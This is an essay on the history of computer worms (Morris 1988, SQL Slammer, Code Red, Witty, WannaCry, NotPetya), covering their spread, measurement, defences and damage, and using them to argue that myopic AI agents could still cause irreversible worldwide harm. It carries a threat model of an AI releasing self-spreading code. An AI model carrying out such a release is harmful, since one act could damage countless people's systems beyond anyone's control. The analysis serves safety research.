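# Computer worms: worldwide damage from a single release, and what it implies for AI systems

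## What a computer worm is and what one release can do

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other machines over a network without needing a person to act at each step. Each copy looks for more machines to infect, so an infection can spread from one computer to many thousands with no further action by the worm's author. SQL Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines worldwide within ten minutes in January 2003. In May 2017, WannaCry locked the files of British hospitals and many other victims. NotPetya followed a few weeks later and caused over $10 billion in damage, according to Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

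Releasing each of these worms took little time, but the worm then kept doing harm without further action from the person who released it, on machines that person had never seen. Limiting an AI system to short-term goals may therefore not make it safe, because a brief action could still cause lasting harm.

### Worms, viruses and operators

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), which described programs called tapeworms that moved between computers. Researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory borrowed the name for programs that did useful work across several machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, and most later writers follow this definition in substance. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until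 someone runs that program. Because a virus has to wait for people to open files, it spreads more slowly than a worm, which moves at the pace of the network.

Usage is looser than this. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the Morris worm of 1988 a virus in its report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). Its investigators knew the distinction but followed popular use. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (2003), Weaver, Paxson and colleagues acknowledge that the line between worms and viruses is "not all that sharp". They count as worms some programs that hide inside ordinary user activity, as long as the user's action is not central to starting them.

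Malware (software written to damage or intrude on computers) can have an operator, a person who looks at what the software has found and decides which machine to attack next. Each further victim then takes more of the operator's time. A worm removes that work, which is why Guan and colleagues say that after the first victim, each additional machine costs the attacker almost nothing.

A worm does not need an operator, but it may have one, and its author can sometimes steer or repair it after release. Code Red II, a worm from 2001, left a back door on each machine it infected, which let anyone with a web browser give the machine commands. The Hybris worm checked Internet discussion groups for new modules.

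### Flaws, patches and payloads

A worm can enter a machine through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider run code on the machine. An exploit is the code or technique that uses that flaw, and a patch is a software update that removes it.

A worm's vulnerable population is the set of machines it can both reach and infect, which may be much smaller than the number of machines running the software it attacks. Code Red, the predecessor of Code Red II, infected about 360,000 of the estimated 10 million machines running the web server it attacked. Weaver and colleagues note that the infected machines may have been essentially all the vulnerable servers reachable from the public Internet.

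Organisations often install a patch months after it is published, partly through neglect and partly out of caution. A patch can break other software, so many organisations save up several patches and test them together before installing any.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone first uses it. Definitions vary a little. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to previously unknown flaws, while the state of Virginia's glossary, in VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, also includes known flaws that have no fix. The Witty worm of 2004 falls just outside both definitions because a patch already existed. The maker of the vulnerable security software published corrected versions on 18 March, according to CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that measures Internet traffic. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) dates the outbreak to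 the evening of 19 March, so customers had had about a day to install the patch.

The payload is whatever a worm does to an infected machine apart from spreading. Many worms have no working payload. Weaver and colleagues called this by far the most common case in 2003, explaining that a bug in the spreading code usually stops the worm, while a worm with a broken payload can still spread. A worm without a payload can still do a lot of harm through the traffic it generates. SQL Slammer had no malicious payload, but it knocked out cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

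Two kinds of payload matter most for lasting damage. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a secret key, and demands money for the key. A wiper destroys data and leaves no working way to recover it. A wiper can look identical to ransomware to the victim because it may also encrypt files and show a ransom demand, but no working key exists. Weaver and colleagues had listed both immediate erasure and encryption for extortion as possible worm payloads before 2017.

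### Preparation, release and spread

People often use "released a worm" to mean everything from writing the first line of code to infecting the last machine. It helps to separate this process into three stages.

Preparing a worm involves finding or learning of a vulnerability, then writing and testing the program. This can take skill and patience, but someone who builds on existing code may need little of either. Slapper's author, for example, put a new exploit into the code of an earlier worm, Scalper. Weaver and colleagues conclude that such reusable code could shrink the time between the publication of a flaw and the release of a worm to almost nothing.

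Release starts the worm spreading, and its author does not need to do anything more. Running a program on one machine can be enough, and investigators then call that machine patient zero. The moment of release can be hard to identify. Federal officials told Spafford that records at Cornell University showed early versions of the Morris worm being tested on campus machines. The worm ran on a Cornell computer at about 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988, but Spafford could not determine whether that was a final test or the release.

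The spread stage covers everything afterwards. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines grows exponentially, and speed is usually measured by how long that number takes to double. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated this doubling time at 8.5 seconds for SQL Slammer (also called Sapphire) and about 37 minutes for Code Red. Growth slows once most of the vulnerable population is infected, and a short equation describes this pattern well. As the worm spreads, administrators disconnect machines, network operators block traffic and vendors write patches, so the final damage depends partly on their response.

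A statement such as "it takes only one act" refers to the release, which may follow months of preparation. Whether that preparation counts depends on the question being asked. Someone who obtains a finished worm can release it without doing the preparation themselves.

### Episodes, horizons and myopic agents

A restaurant hires a cook for a single evening and pays by the number of plates served before closing. The evening is the cook's *episode*. In AI, an episode is the bounded stretch of activity, such as one task or session, over which a system acts and its trainers score it. The cook's *horizon* is how far into the future the cook's goals extend, and here it ends at closing time. An agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) is *myopic* if its goals concern only the current step or episode. This cook is myopic, and so has no reason to serve fewer plates tonight in order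 to win a better job next month. The pay also gives the cook no reason to turn off the gas before leaving.

Some researchers hope that AI systems will be safer if they care only about near-term outcomes. Much of the behaviour these researchers fear, such as gathering resources or feigning good conduct until oversight weakens, benefits an agent only later. An agent that doesn't care about later outcomes would have no reason to sacrifice anything for such a plan now.

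### The claim in five premises

Worms suggest an argument against relying on that hope. It runs as follows, with the last premise meant to follow from the other four:

1. One act is enough to start the damage.
2. The effect is worldwide.
3. No further direction is needed after the act.
4. The effect cannot be undone.
5. Therefore limiting how far ahead an agent's goals reach does not limit the harm it can do.

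"Worldwide" can mean that a worm has victims in many countries or that it affects a large share of the world's computers. SQL Slammer was worldwide only in the first sense. Moore and colleagues recorded about 75,000 infected addresses, some 43 percent of them in the United States, 12 percent in South Korea and 6 percent in China, but these machines were a small fraction of those online.

The conclusion is about the harm a release would do, not the agent's motive. Premise 5 could be true even if a myopic agent had no wish to release a worm, as long as the harm did not depend on the agent caring about what happened afterward. A short horizon could make a release less likely without making it less destructive. Theories of myopic agents help mainly with estimating that likelihood, while the history of worms helps mainly with estimating the damage.

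### Three senses of "irreversible"

Premise 4 hides a further ambiguity, because "cannot be undone" may refer to the release, the infection or the loss.

A release is irreversible if its author cannot recall the worm. Spafford found no mechanism in the Morris worm's code to halt its spread, so its author at Cornell could not have stopped the copies already running elsewhere, even if he had changed his mind. Some worms contain a kill switch, a condition in their own code that makes them stop. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, reported in its 2017 investigation that a security researcher activated WannaCry's kill switch. This had some of the same effect as a recall by the author.

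An infection is irreversible if nobody can eradicate the worm from the machines and networks where it runs. How completely and how quickly a worm can be removed varies. According to GAO, most sites had removed the Morris worm after two days, but monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December, a month after the release. The Witty worm faded faster. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC 2004) counted about 12,000 infected machines, half of which were inactive twelve hours after the worm began to spread. SDSC attributes this partly to filtering and patching and partly to the worm's effect on its hosts, so an infection can disappear because the worm has disabled the machine.

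A loss is irreversible if nobody can restore what the victims had before. The Morris worm destroyed no files and mostly wasted staff time and computing time. Witty deleted randomly chosen sections of the hard drive, according to CAIDA's description, which the blog post *The Witty Worm was special* reproduces. Such data is gone for good unless the owner kept a copy out of the worm's reach. Backups cannot restore some losses, such as the time patients spent waiting for rebooked appointments after WannaCry. England's health service identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of that worm and estimated the full number at over 19,000.

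A release can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the others. Morris could not recall his worm, but administrators eradicated it and had no destroyed files to restore. Showing that a release cannot be recalled (the first sense) therefore does not show that its damage cannot be repaired (the third), and the most serious harm would involve damage that cannot be repaired.

### Five worms from 1988 to 2017

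The figures below vary in reliability. The familiar figure of 6,000 machines for the Morris worm was reportedly extrapolated from the share of machines infected at MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked around over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The SQL Slammer figure is a lower bound. For WannaCry, Guan and colleagues give only an order of magnitude. NotPetya has no reliable worldwide count, so its scale is usually expressed in money.

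The last column gives the time between the patch and the worm's release. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same vulnerability. A patch had been available since March 2017, and the health service's own technology body had issued critical alerts about the vulnerability in March and April.

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Payload | Age of the patch at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | 1,000–3,000, or up to 6,000 | None | No patch; first interim fix within 12 hours of discovery |
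| SQL Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 | None | About six months |
| Witty | 2004 | About 12,000 | Deleted random sections of the hard drive | About one day |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Hundreds of thousands | Ransomware | About two months |
| NotPetya | 2017 | No reliable count; over $10 billion in damage | Wiper that looked like ransomware | Over three months |

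## The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he released his worm. The Internet then connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. Many of its system administrators were scientists who did the job part-time.

Cornell's mail logs suggest that Morris had been testing one of the worm's methods of entry since 19 October. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis from MIT (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), puts the start of the worm at 5:01:59 p.m. on 2 November. It reached a second Cornell machine about two minutes later. Other investigators thought the outbreak began on an MIT machine, through a remote login from Cornell. Nobody had yet examined the infected Cornell machines, so Eichin and Rochlis left the question open.

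The worm reached Stanford by 9 p.m., Berkeley an hour later and Utah before midnight, according to Spafford's chronology. By early morning it had disrupted most major research centres in the United States and spread to several sites overseas.

### Several ways in

The worm entered machines in several ways. It exploited flaws in two widely used programs, one that delivered mail and one that answered queries about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords, which worked well because people chose common words. Some sites reported that it had quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. From an infected machine, it could often enter neighbouring ones without a password because administrators had set them up to trust each other's users.

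The worm spread by several routes, so closing one left the others open. On the afternoon of 3 November, staff at Purdue University found that machines with a repaired mail program had caught the worm again.

A program compiled for one make of computer will not usually run on another, so Morris gave the worm two compiled versions, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for VAX computers, and it tried each in turn. Both ran variants of Unix developed at Berkeley. Other machines were safe even when the worm found them. According to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), Ohio State University escaped entirely because the machines the worm could find there were of other types. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours but had no machine that the worm could infect.

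### How the copies piled up

Morris's code included a check for duplicate copies on the same machine. A new copy looked for another already running there, and if it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, marked itself to quit. But one new copy in seven skipped this check, and no later copy could remove it. Spafford thinks Morris added the exception to defeat an obvious defence, in which an administrator runs a decoy that answers the check and makes real copies quit.

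A short calculation shows what the exception did. Suppose that *n* copies reach a machine one after another, and that the check works perfectly whenever a copy makes it. On average *n*/7 of them skip the check and stay for good. The others eliminate each other until one is left. The expected number still running is

*n*/7 + 1 − (1/7)^*n*

The last term is the chance that every copy skipped the check, in which case there is no extra survivor. It is negligible after the first few arrivals.

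| Copies that have arrived | Expected number still running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 70 | 11 |
| 210 | 31 |

Every row of the right-hand column would be 1 without the exception, which lets the number grow without limit. Arrivals on the scale of the last row are plausible, because one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell alone between midnight and 7:30 a.m., though Spafford does not say how many succeeded.

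Real machines ran more copies of the worm than the formula suggests. A copy that lost the coin toss worked through part of its password guessing, which took a lot of computing time, before it quit. If 30 copies arrived every hour, roughly the rate of attempts at Chicago, and each losing copy took 20 minutes to quit (an assumed figure), about nine losing copies would be running at any moment in addition to the permanent ones.

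The check was also unreliable. Eichin and Rochlis found that it could fail when several copies arrived within seconds of each other, or when a busy machine responded too slowly. A copy whose check failed this way stopped checking and became permanent. An overloaded machine therefore kept more of the copies that reached it, which overloaded it further. It probably also attacked other machines faster, since each copy went through its list of targets in a different order.

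Administrators could see the result in the load average, which counts the programs waiting to run. A gateway machine (one that connects a site to the rest of the network) normally had a load below 10 at night. At the University of Utah, the load reached 100 within an hour or so of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

Spafford blames a lack of understanding of how the program would spread and how much load it would create. Testing one copy on one machine would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when many infected machines were attacking each other.

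### How many machines, at what cost

The figure of 6,000 infected machines is based on a single estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. GAO pointed out that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. No organisation was responsible for counting, so no official figure exists.

Spafford later wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of machines, which would mean fewer than 3,000. That fits the Harvard researcher's range of 1,000 to 3,000. But someone at Stanford wrote that week that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, the worm reached more than 1,250 machines at Stanford alone, and the bottom of the range looks too low.

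The cost estimates are even weaker. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own losses at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its at $100,000, both mainly in staff time. Together these losses exceed the low end of his range for the whole Internet.

At the other extreme, Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, reported 6,200 infected computers and $96 million in disruption, or about $15,500 per machine. Geymont (1989), in *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, reported that a Cornell commission of inquiry rejected the $96 million figure as grossly exaggerated and self-serving. A few million dollars is probably a reasonable guess, but nobody collected the data needed for a better one.

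Programmers at Berkeley had posted repairs for both flaws by late on 3 November, about a day after the release, but some of the repairs were corrupted in transit and many sites had to wait until the next day. Most machines were back on the Internet by 8 November. Almost a month after the release, some sites had still not reconnected, because they doubted that the network was safe, and several manufacturers had not supplied patches.

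The worm left files intact and disclosed no private data, but GAO warned against taking much comfort from this. Computer experts told its investigators that a few changes to the program could have made it erase files or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

### What Morris intended

Spafford studied decompiled copies of the worm and found that it wrote to disk only to install itself, and that it sent out no information from the machines it infected. He called it "benign in intent", provided that only one version existed. A programmer of Morris's ability could easily have added a destructive command. The worm's check for existing copies also suggests benign intent, since someone who wanted to clog the network would have had little reason to include it.

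Other parts of the program are harder to reconcile with a harmless experiment. Morris scrambled the text inside it and had it delete its own files and restart regularly under a new process number, all of which made it harder to find and study. It also tried to contact a machine at Berkeley, possibly to throw suspicion on people there. Starting it required a complicated command, so an accidental launch is unlikely. Spafford concluded that Morris had designed the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be difficult to stop.

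In his later account, Spafford was more cautious about Morris's motives. He thought the lack of damage might have been an accident, and that Morris might have meant to clog the Internet. He added that comments in Morris's code, which the Cornell commission had reported, "suggested even more sinister possibilities".

Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reports that the commission had files from Morris's computer account and telephone records. The commission concluded that he had acted alone, but it could only guess at his reasons because he declined to be interviewed. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quotes the commission's suggestion that the worm may have been "the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker". The commission did not think this excused him, and Geymont quotes it as calling the release "a juvenile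 act that ignored the clear potential consequences".

On this evidence, Morris probably meant the worm to enter a great many machines and stay hidden, not to crash them. The crashes came from a design error that overloaded the machines and caused much of the harm. Some harm would have occurred without the error, because administrators would still have had to remove the worm and check their files, but they might not have found it for some time. Eichin and Rochlis think people noticed the worm so soon because of the overload, which therefore also helped to end the harm.

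The damage therefore did not require a destructive aim. Someone who considered only whether Morris wanted to hurt people would have had little reason to expect thousands of machines to fail overnight. A court later convicted him without requiring proof that he meant to cause damage.

### The warning that came too late

Morris could not recall the worm, so the best he could do was tell other people how to stop it. During the night he telephoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. He wrote that "there may be a virus loose on the internet", gave three steps for stopping it, and added that he hoped it was a hoax. He explained two days later that he had stayed anonymous to avoid questions about how he knew.

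The advice Sudduth posted was good. One step dealt with the flaw in the program that answered queries about users. Eichin and Rochlis believe that only the worm's author could have known about that part of the attack at the time. Programmers at several universities spent much of the day working it out for themselves. One of them found the flaw at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his email until after the crisis. At 7:37 p.m., sixteen hours after Sudduth's post, a description of the flaw reached the mailing list that Spafford ran for people fighting the worm.

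Sudduth's message was still in transit. It had to pass through a relay machine that was probably off the network for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis describe a delay of 20 hours there and another six before the message reached their system at MIT. But the delivery stamps they reproduce show it arriving at MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, 5 November, about fifty hours after Sudduth sent it. Most sites had removed the worm by then.

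The outbreak itself had blocked the warning. Overloaded machines were slow to pass on mail, and many administrators had switched off their mail when they learned that the worm was using it to spread. Eichin and Rochlis call switching it off a serious mistake, because sites then couldn't get the fixes by mail, while the worm could still get in by other routes.

Prompt delivery of the anonymous message would have helped, but Morris could not recall the worm once it was out and depended on other people to reduce the damage. Each administrator would still have had to read the message, believe it and repair the machines at their own site, starting in the middle of the night.

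### The first emergency response team

The people responding to the worm had no plan to follow. GAO found that users who detected it did not know whom to tell. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no Unix expert on site to evaluate it. Specialists who already knew each other did much of the successful work. Officials and researchers who met on 8 November to review the outbreak recommended a permanent crisis centre.

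DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, the first organisation of its kind. GAO dates the founding to mid-November 1988. Spafford attributes it partly to a break-in on a military network on 29 November, but if GAO's date is right, the break-in came too late to have prompted the decision.

CERT started with a coordination centre of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate the response to emergencies and collect information about flaws and their repairs in one place. It could recommend a patch but had no authority to make anyone install it.

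## SQL Slammer, 2003

CERT could recommend patches, but by 2002 there were too many for most organisations to keep up with. CERT reported over 2,000 vulnerabilities that year, according to *Slammer* (Panko, 2003). One flaw was in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. Microsoft published a patch in July 2002 and labelled it critical, but six months later tens of thousands of machines still did not have it.

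The patch was hard to install. Administrators had to make many of its changes by hand, and a later Microsoft patch could undo the protection unless they chose a particular option. An easier version came out eight days before the worm, and many firms were probably still testing it. Other programs contained a small edition of the database software, so people had it on their computers without knowing. At the security company TruSecure, half of the 4,000 computers on the corporate network were vulnerable. The worm hit Microsoft's own network hard.

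SQL Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, when it was still Friday evening in California.

### Measuring a ten-minute outbreak

Slammer had finished most of its spread before anyone could count the infected machines, so researchers reconstructed the outbreak from its traffic. They used network telescopes, which are blocks of mostly unused Internet addresses where a monitor records everything that arrives. Because Slammer chose its targets at random, a telescope that covered a known fraction of the Internet's addresses received roughly that fraction of the worm's scans, which are attempts to infect whatever machine is at an address. In *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues effectively monitored about one address in 16,000 and scaled up from the scans they recorded.

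The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. The worm reached its peak of more than 55 million scans a second after about three minutes, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

The count of about 75,000 infected machines is a lower bound because the worm's author made mistakes in its random number generator. Each copy could reach only some of the Internet's addresses, and many never scanned the addresses that researchers were monitoring. When the first news reports appeared, monitoring sites had found at least 39,000 infected computers, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Virus-like infection generates global Internet gridlock*.

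The timing of individual infections is also uncertain, because a telescope detects an infected machine only once the machine happens to scan it. The total scanning rate can be measured more reliably, and the researchers used it to estimate what share of the vulnerable machines the worm had infected.

### The equation of spread

A worm that picks targets at random spreads according to the same equation as an infection in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In July 2001, Stuart Staniford, who later helped measure Slammer, applied the equation to Code Red in a post to the Security Incidents mailing list.

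Let *a* be the share of the vulnerable population that the worm has infected. Let *K* be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per second at the start, when almost none of them has the worm yet. Later on, a share *a* of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it causes only *K*(1 − *a*) new infections per second. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

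While *a* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ *K*. As *a* approaches 1, most of the vulnerable machines that scans find are already infected, and growth slows toward zero. The result is an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), give a formula for *K*:

*K* = scans per second per machine × vulnerable population ÷ 2^32

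The number 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is how many addresses the Internet's numbering system allowed. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, one scan in about 57,000 would find one of them. Infected machines averaged roughly 4,000 scans a second early in the outbreak, so

*K* = 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

Each infected machine would then find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. Starting from a single machine, the equation gives these times:

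| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Number of machines | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750 | 1 min 35 s |
| 10% | 7,500 | 2 min 9 s |
| 50% | 37,500 | 2 min 41 s |
| 90% | 67,500 | 3 min 12 s |
| 99% | 74,250 | 3 min 46 s |

Slammer had infected less than 1 percent of its targets halfway through the time it took to infect 90 percent. An administrator who noticed it at that point would have had about a minute and a half before it infected nearly all the rest.

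The calculated growth is somewhat slower than measured. Moore and colleagues estimated from the traffic that each infected machine initially infected about seven others per minute, which makes *K* about 0.12 per second. A vulnerable population of about 125,000 or a higher scanning rate in the first minute would explain the difference. The larger population is plausible because 75,000 is only a lower bound.

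Moore and colleagues treat seven infections a minute as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds, but 8.5 seconds is roughly 1 ÷ *K*, the average time one machine takes to infect another. The number of infected machines doubles faster than that, in about 6 seconds (ln 2 ÷ *K*), because each new victim starts infecting others at once. The published doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes, seems to be too long by the same factor and would be about 26 minutes when corrected, so the comparison between the two worms still holds.

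### Why the last machines took longer

The equation assumes that every infected machine keeps scanning at the same rate, but Slammer's machines could not. At 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million scans a second, more than five times the measured peak. Machines at the same site shared its Internet connection, so once one or two filled it, further infections there added very little scanning. Some networks failed altogether under the load.

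A crude correction is to follow the equation until the total scan rate reaches 55 million a second, then hold it there. The rate reaches that level after about 2 minutes 20 seconds, when some 14,000 machines are infected. From then on, each remaining vulnerable machine has about a 1.3 percent chance per second of receiving a scan, and the worm reaches 90 percent after about five minutes instead of 3.2. The real outbreak may have taken longer, since Moore and colleagues estimate that the worm, at its peak rate, needed a little over ten minutes to scan 90 percent of the Internet.

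Congestion also affected what the telescopes recorded, so it is hard to be more precise. In *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, Serazzi and Zanero simulated an Internet of many networks joined by links of limited capacity. Their worm spread freely inside each network but had to compete for capacity on the links. When some overloaded links failed in the simulation, the scans visible to an outside observer abruptly stopped increasing, much as they had in the Slammer data, but infections only slowed down. Slammer's infections may therefore not have levelled off when its recorded scans did.

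### Code Red and the wait for a reply

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, spread much more slowly than Slammer, even though far more machines were vulnerable to it. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, describes two versions. In the first, which appeared on 12 July, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly scanned machines that earlier copies had already tried. The second, which appeared on 19 July, differed only in giving each copy different lists. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, peaking at about 2,000 a minute.

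Code Red had nearly five times as many vulnerable machines to find as Slammer, so each of its scans was nearly five times as likely to reach one. Slammer spread faster because it made many more scans in the same time. Code Red could not send its code to a machine until that machine had answered an opening message. Most random addresses gave no answer, and the worm had to wait for a time limit to pass before it moved on. It made about a hundred attempts in parallel, but nearly all of them were waiting at any moment, so a faster Internet connection would have made little difference.

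The whole Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single message that needed no reply. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its connection would carry them. The highest rate researchers observed from one machine was 26,000 scans a second.

Moore and colleagues observed Code Red making roughly 11 scans a second, but SpaceDaily's *Sapphire Slams A Worm Into .Earth* (2003) carried a press statement from the Slammer researchers that put the rate at six. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and six scans a second, the formula for *K* gives about 1.8 new infections per machine per hour, close to the 1.6 that fits the observed growth. Eleven scans a second gives 3.3, about twice as fast as the worm spread, so the lower estimate is probably nearer to the effective rate.

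Code Red's slower pace gave people some time to react, but they used little of it. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC and start again on 1 August. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day despite heavy news coverage. When the worm returned, it infected about 275,000 machines on the first day. The patched share rose sharply only after that, from 32 to 64 percent.

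### Filtering after an hour

Network operators reacted to Slammer quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its messages, and the flood of traffic began to subside. *Slammer Worm Dissection* describes the conditions for blocking the worm as ideal, because its messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services depended on. If the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

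The filters prevented almost no infections, because an operator who acted after an hour could protect at most some of the few vulnerable machines that the worm had not yet reached. Blocking the traffic freed the network for other services, but the infected machines behind the filters stayed infected until someone repaired them.

Even skilled and attentive staff were too slow to affect the spread. Berkeley Lab's *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003) describes how engineers there, working on a Friday evening, contained the worm within two hours of discovering it. This reduced the damage to their own network and some others, but most infections elsewhere had happened long before. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center issued its first advisory 13 hours after the worm began to spread. According to Panko, the centre said it had waited until it knew the full details, while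 a White House official said the centre had lacked the right staff that weekend.

Robert Morris tried to get a warning out while his worm was spreading. Slammer's author, whom nobody has identified, would not have had time to warn anyone, even if they had regretted the release a minute later.

People noticed Slammer, like the Morris worm, because of the load it created. *Slammer Worm Dissection* estimates that if the worm had spread for only ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

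### How quickly a defence must react

People cannot react within minutes, so the defence must be automatic. *Internet Quarantine* tests how fast it would have to be by simulating a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten scans a second from each infected one. The paper compares address blacklisting, which ignores all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks traffic containing the worm's code, whichever machine sends it.

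In the first simulations, every machine in the world had the defence, and all of them received each alert at the same moment. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if the worm infected no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines within a day in 95 of 100 outbreaks. They chose this test over the average outcome because luck in the first few scans greatly affects how an outbreak develops. Without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55 percent of vulnerable machines in four hours, and up to 80 percent in the faster runs.

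Against the simulated Code Red, blacklisting worked if the system reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. Content filtering could take up to 2 hours, because the first alert was enough to block every copy. Faster worms left less time to react. At 100 scans a second, holding the worm to 10 percent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 scans a second, filtering had to begin within 2 minutes.

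Slammer was close to this last case. *K* depends only on the product of scanning rate and vulnerable population, so Slammer's 4,000 scans a second among 75,000 machines gave it the same *K* as about 830 scans a second among 360,000. A perfect worldwide filter would therefore have had little more than two minutes to detect the worm, describe it and start blocking it everywhere.

No such filter existed, and the researchers found that partial filtering is much less effective. In one simulation, the 100 largest Internet providers all filtered the worm, covering 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. A worm making 100 scans a second still infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines, even if filtering started within a second, because infected machines sent so many scans that enough got through on the remaining paths to keep it spreading. When half of all customer networks filtered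 their own traffic instead, they could not limit even a worm as slow as Code Red to 10 percent of the vulnerable machines.

Serazzi and Zanero object that a global blacklist is unrealistic in any case. They also warn that automatic defences make mistakes, and that an attacker could trick one into cutting off legitimate traffic. Many administrators were wary of such defences for that reason. These results describe the Internet of 2003, but the difficulty with Slammer does not depend on the details of that network. The worm reached its full scanning rate in about three minutes, which is less time than a person would have needed to read an alert and decide how to respond.

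### Harm without a payload

Slammer did all its harm by sending copies of itself. One infected machine could fill a site's whole Internet connection, which cut off every other computer there, and the load crashed some of the equipment that directs traffic. The worm also took database servers out of service, so many businesses could not process transactions.

Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped serving customers. Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights after the worm overwhelmed its online ticketing and check-in kiosks, according to a news report on the Information Security News mailing list. Dispatchers at an emergency call centre near Seattle had to work on paper. Panko reports that the centre served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments. A medical centre in Boston also went back to paper for patient orders and other work during about six hours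 of slowdowns.

Most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections. Out-Law reported that five of the 13 root servers, which hold the top level of the Internet's directory of names, failed for several hours. The companies that run the Internet's main long-distance links mostly kept them stable.

The worm disrupted even some organizations that had patched their servers. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had done so by July 2002, but infected desktop computers still congested its network. The worm also disrupted cash machines. Howard Schmidt, a cyber-security adviser to President Bush, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that nobody would have expected a demand for bandwidth to affect them. If specialists like him could not predict which services would fail, the worm's author probably could not have either.

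Panko thinks the disruption would have been much worse if the worm had been released in the middle of a European or American working day. Nothing known about the worm's author shows whether the timing was deliberate.

### How service returned

Most services came back within a day. A Bank of America spokeswoman told CBS News that nearly all the bank's cash machines were working again before Saturday evening, and that the worm had never endangered customers' accounts or private data.

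Repairing an infected machine was simple. Restarting it removed the worm, but most machines caught it again within minutes if reconnected without the patch. Many operators shut the machine down, disconnected it, installed the patch and switched it back on. The researchers' press statement reported "few, if any, ill effects" from this procedure. Slammer had deleted no files, so the owners had no data to recover, but customers, passengers and hospital staff had lost hours of their time.

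The repair was easy only because the worm had no payload. Panko argued that Slammer was too small to carry a destructive one. Nicholas Weaver, who had helped to analyse the worm, disagreed, saying in the press statement that a slightly larger version could have erased infected machines' hard drives. If he was right, the worm's author could have destroyed data on most of the world's vulnerable machines before anyone had time to disconnect them.

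## The Witty worm, 2004

Fourteen months after Slammer, someone released the Witty worm, which was similar but, unlike Slammer, erased data on the machines it infected. It attacked firewall and intrusion-detection programs made by one American company, Internet Security Systems (ISS). These programs inspect network traffic for signs of attack. A flaw in a component that examined messages from the chat service ICQ let the worm take over a machine with a single message.

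Witty began to spread at 8:45 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 19 March 2004. Shannon and Moore estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines, nearly all of them within about 45 minutes. The infected machines were in many countries, with 26 percent in the United States, 7 percent in Britain, and about 3 percent each in Canada and China.

### One day's notice

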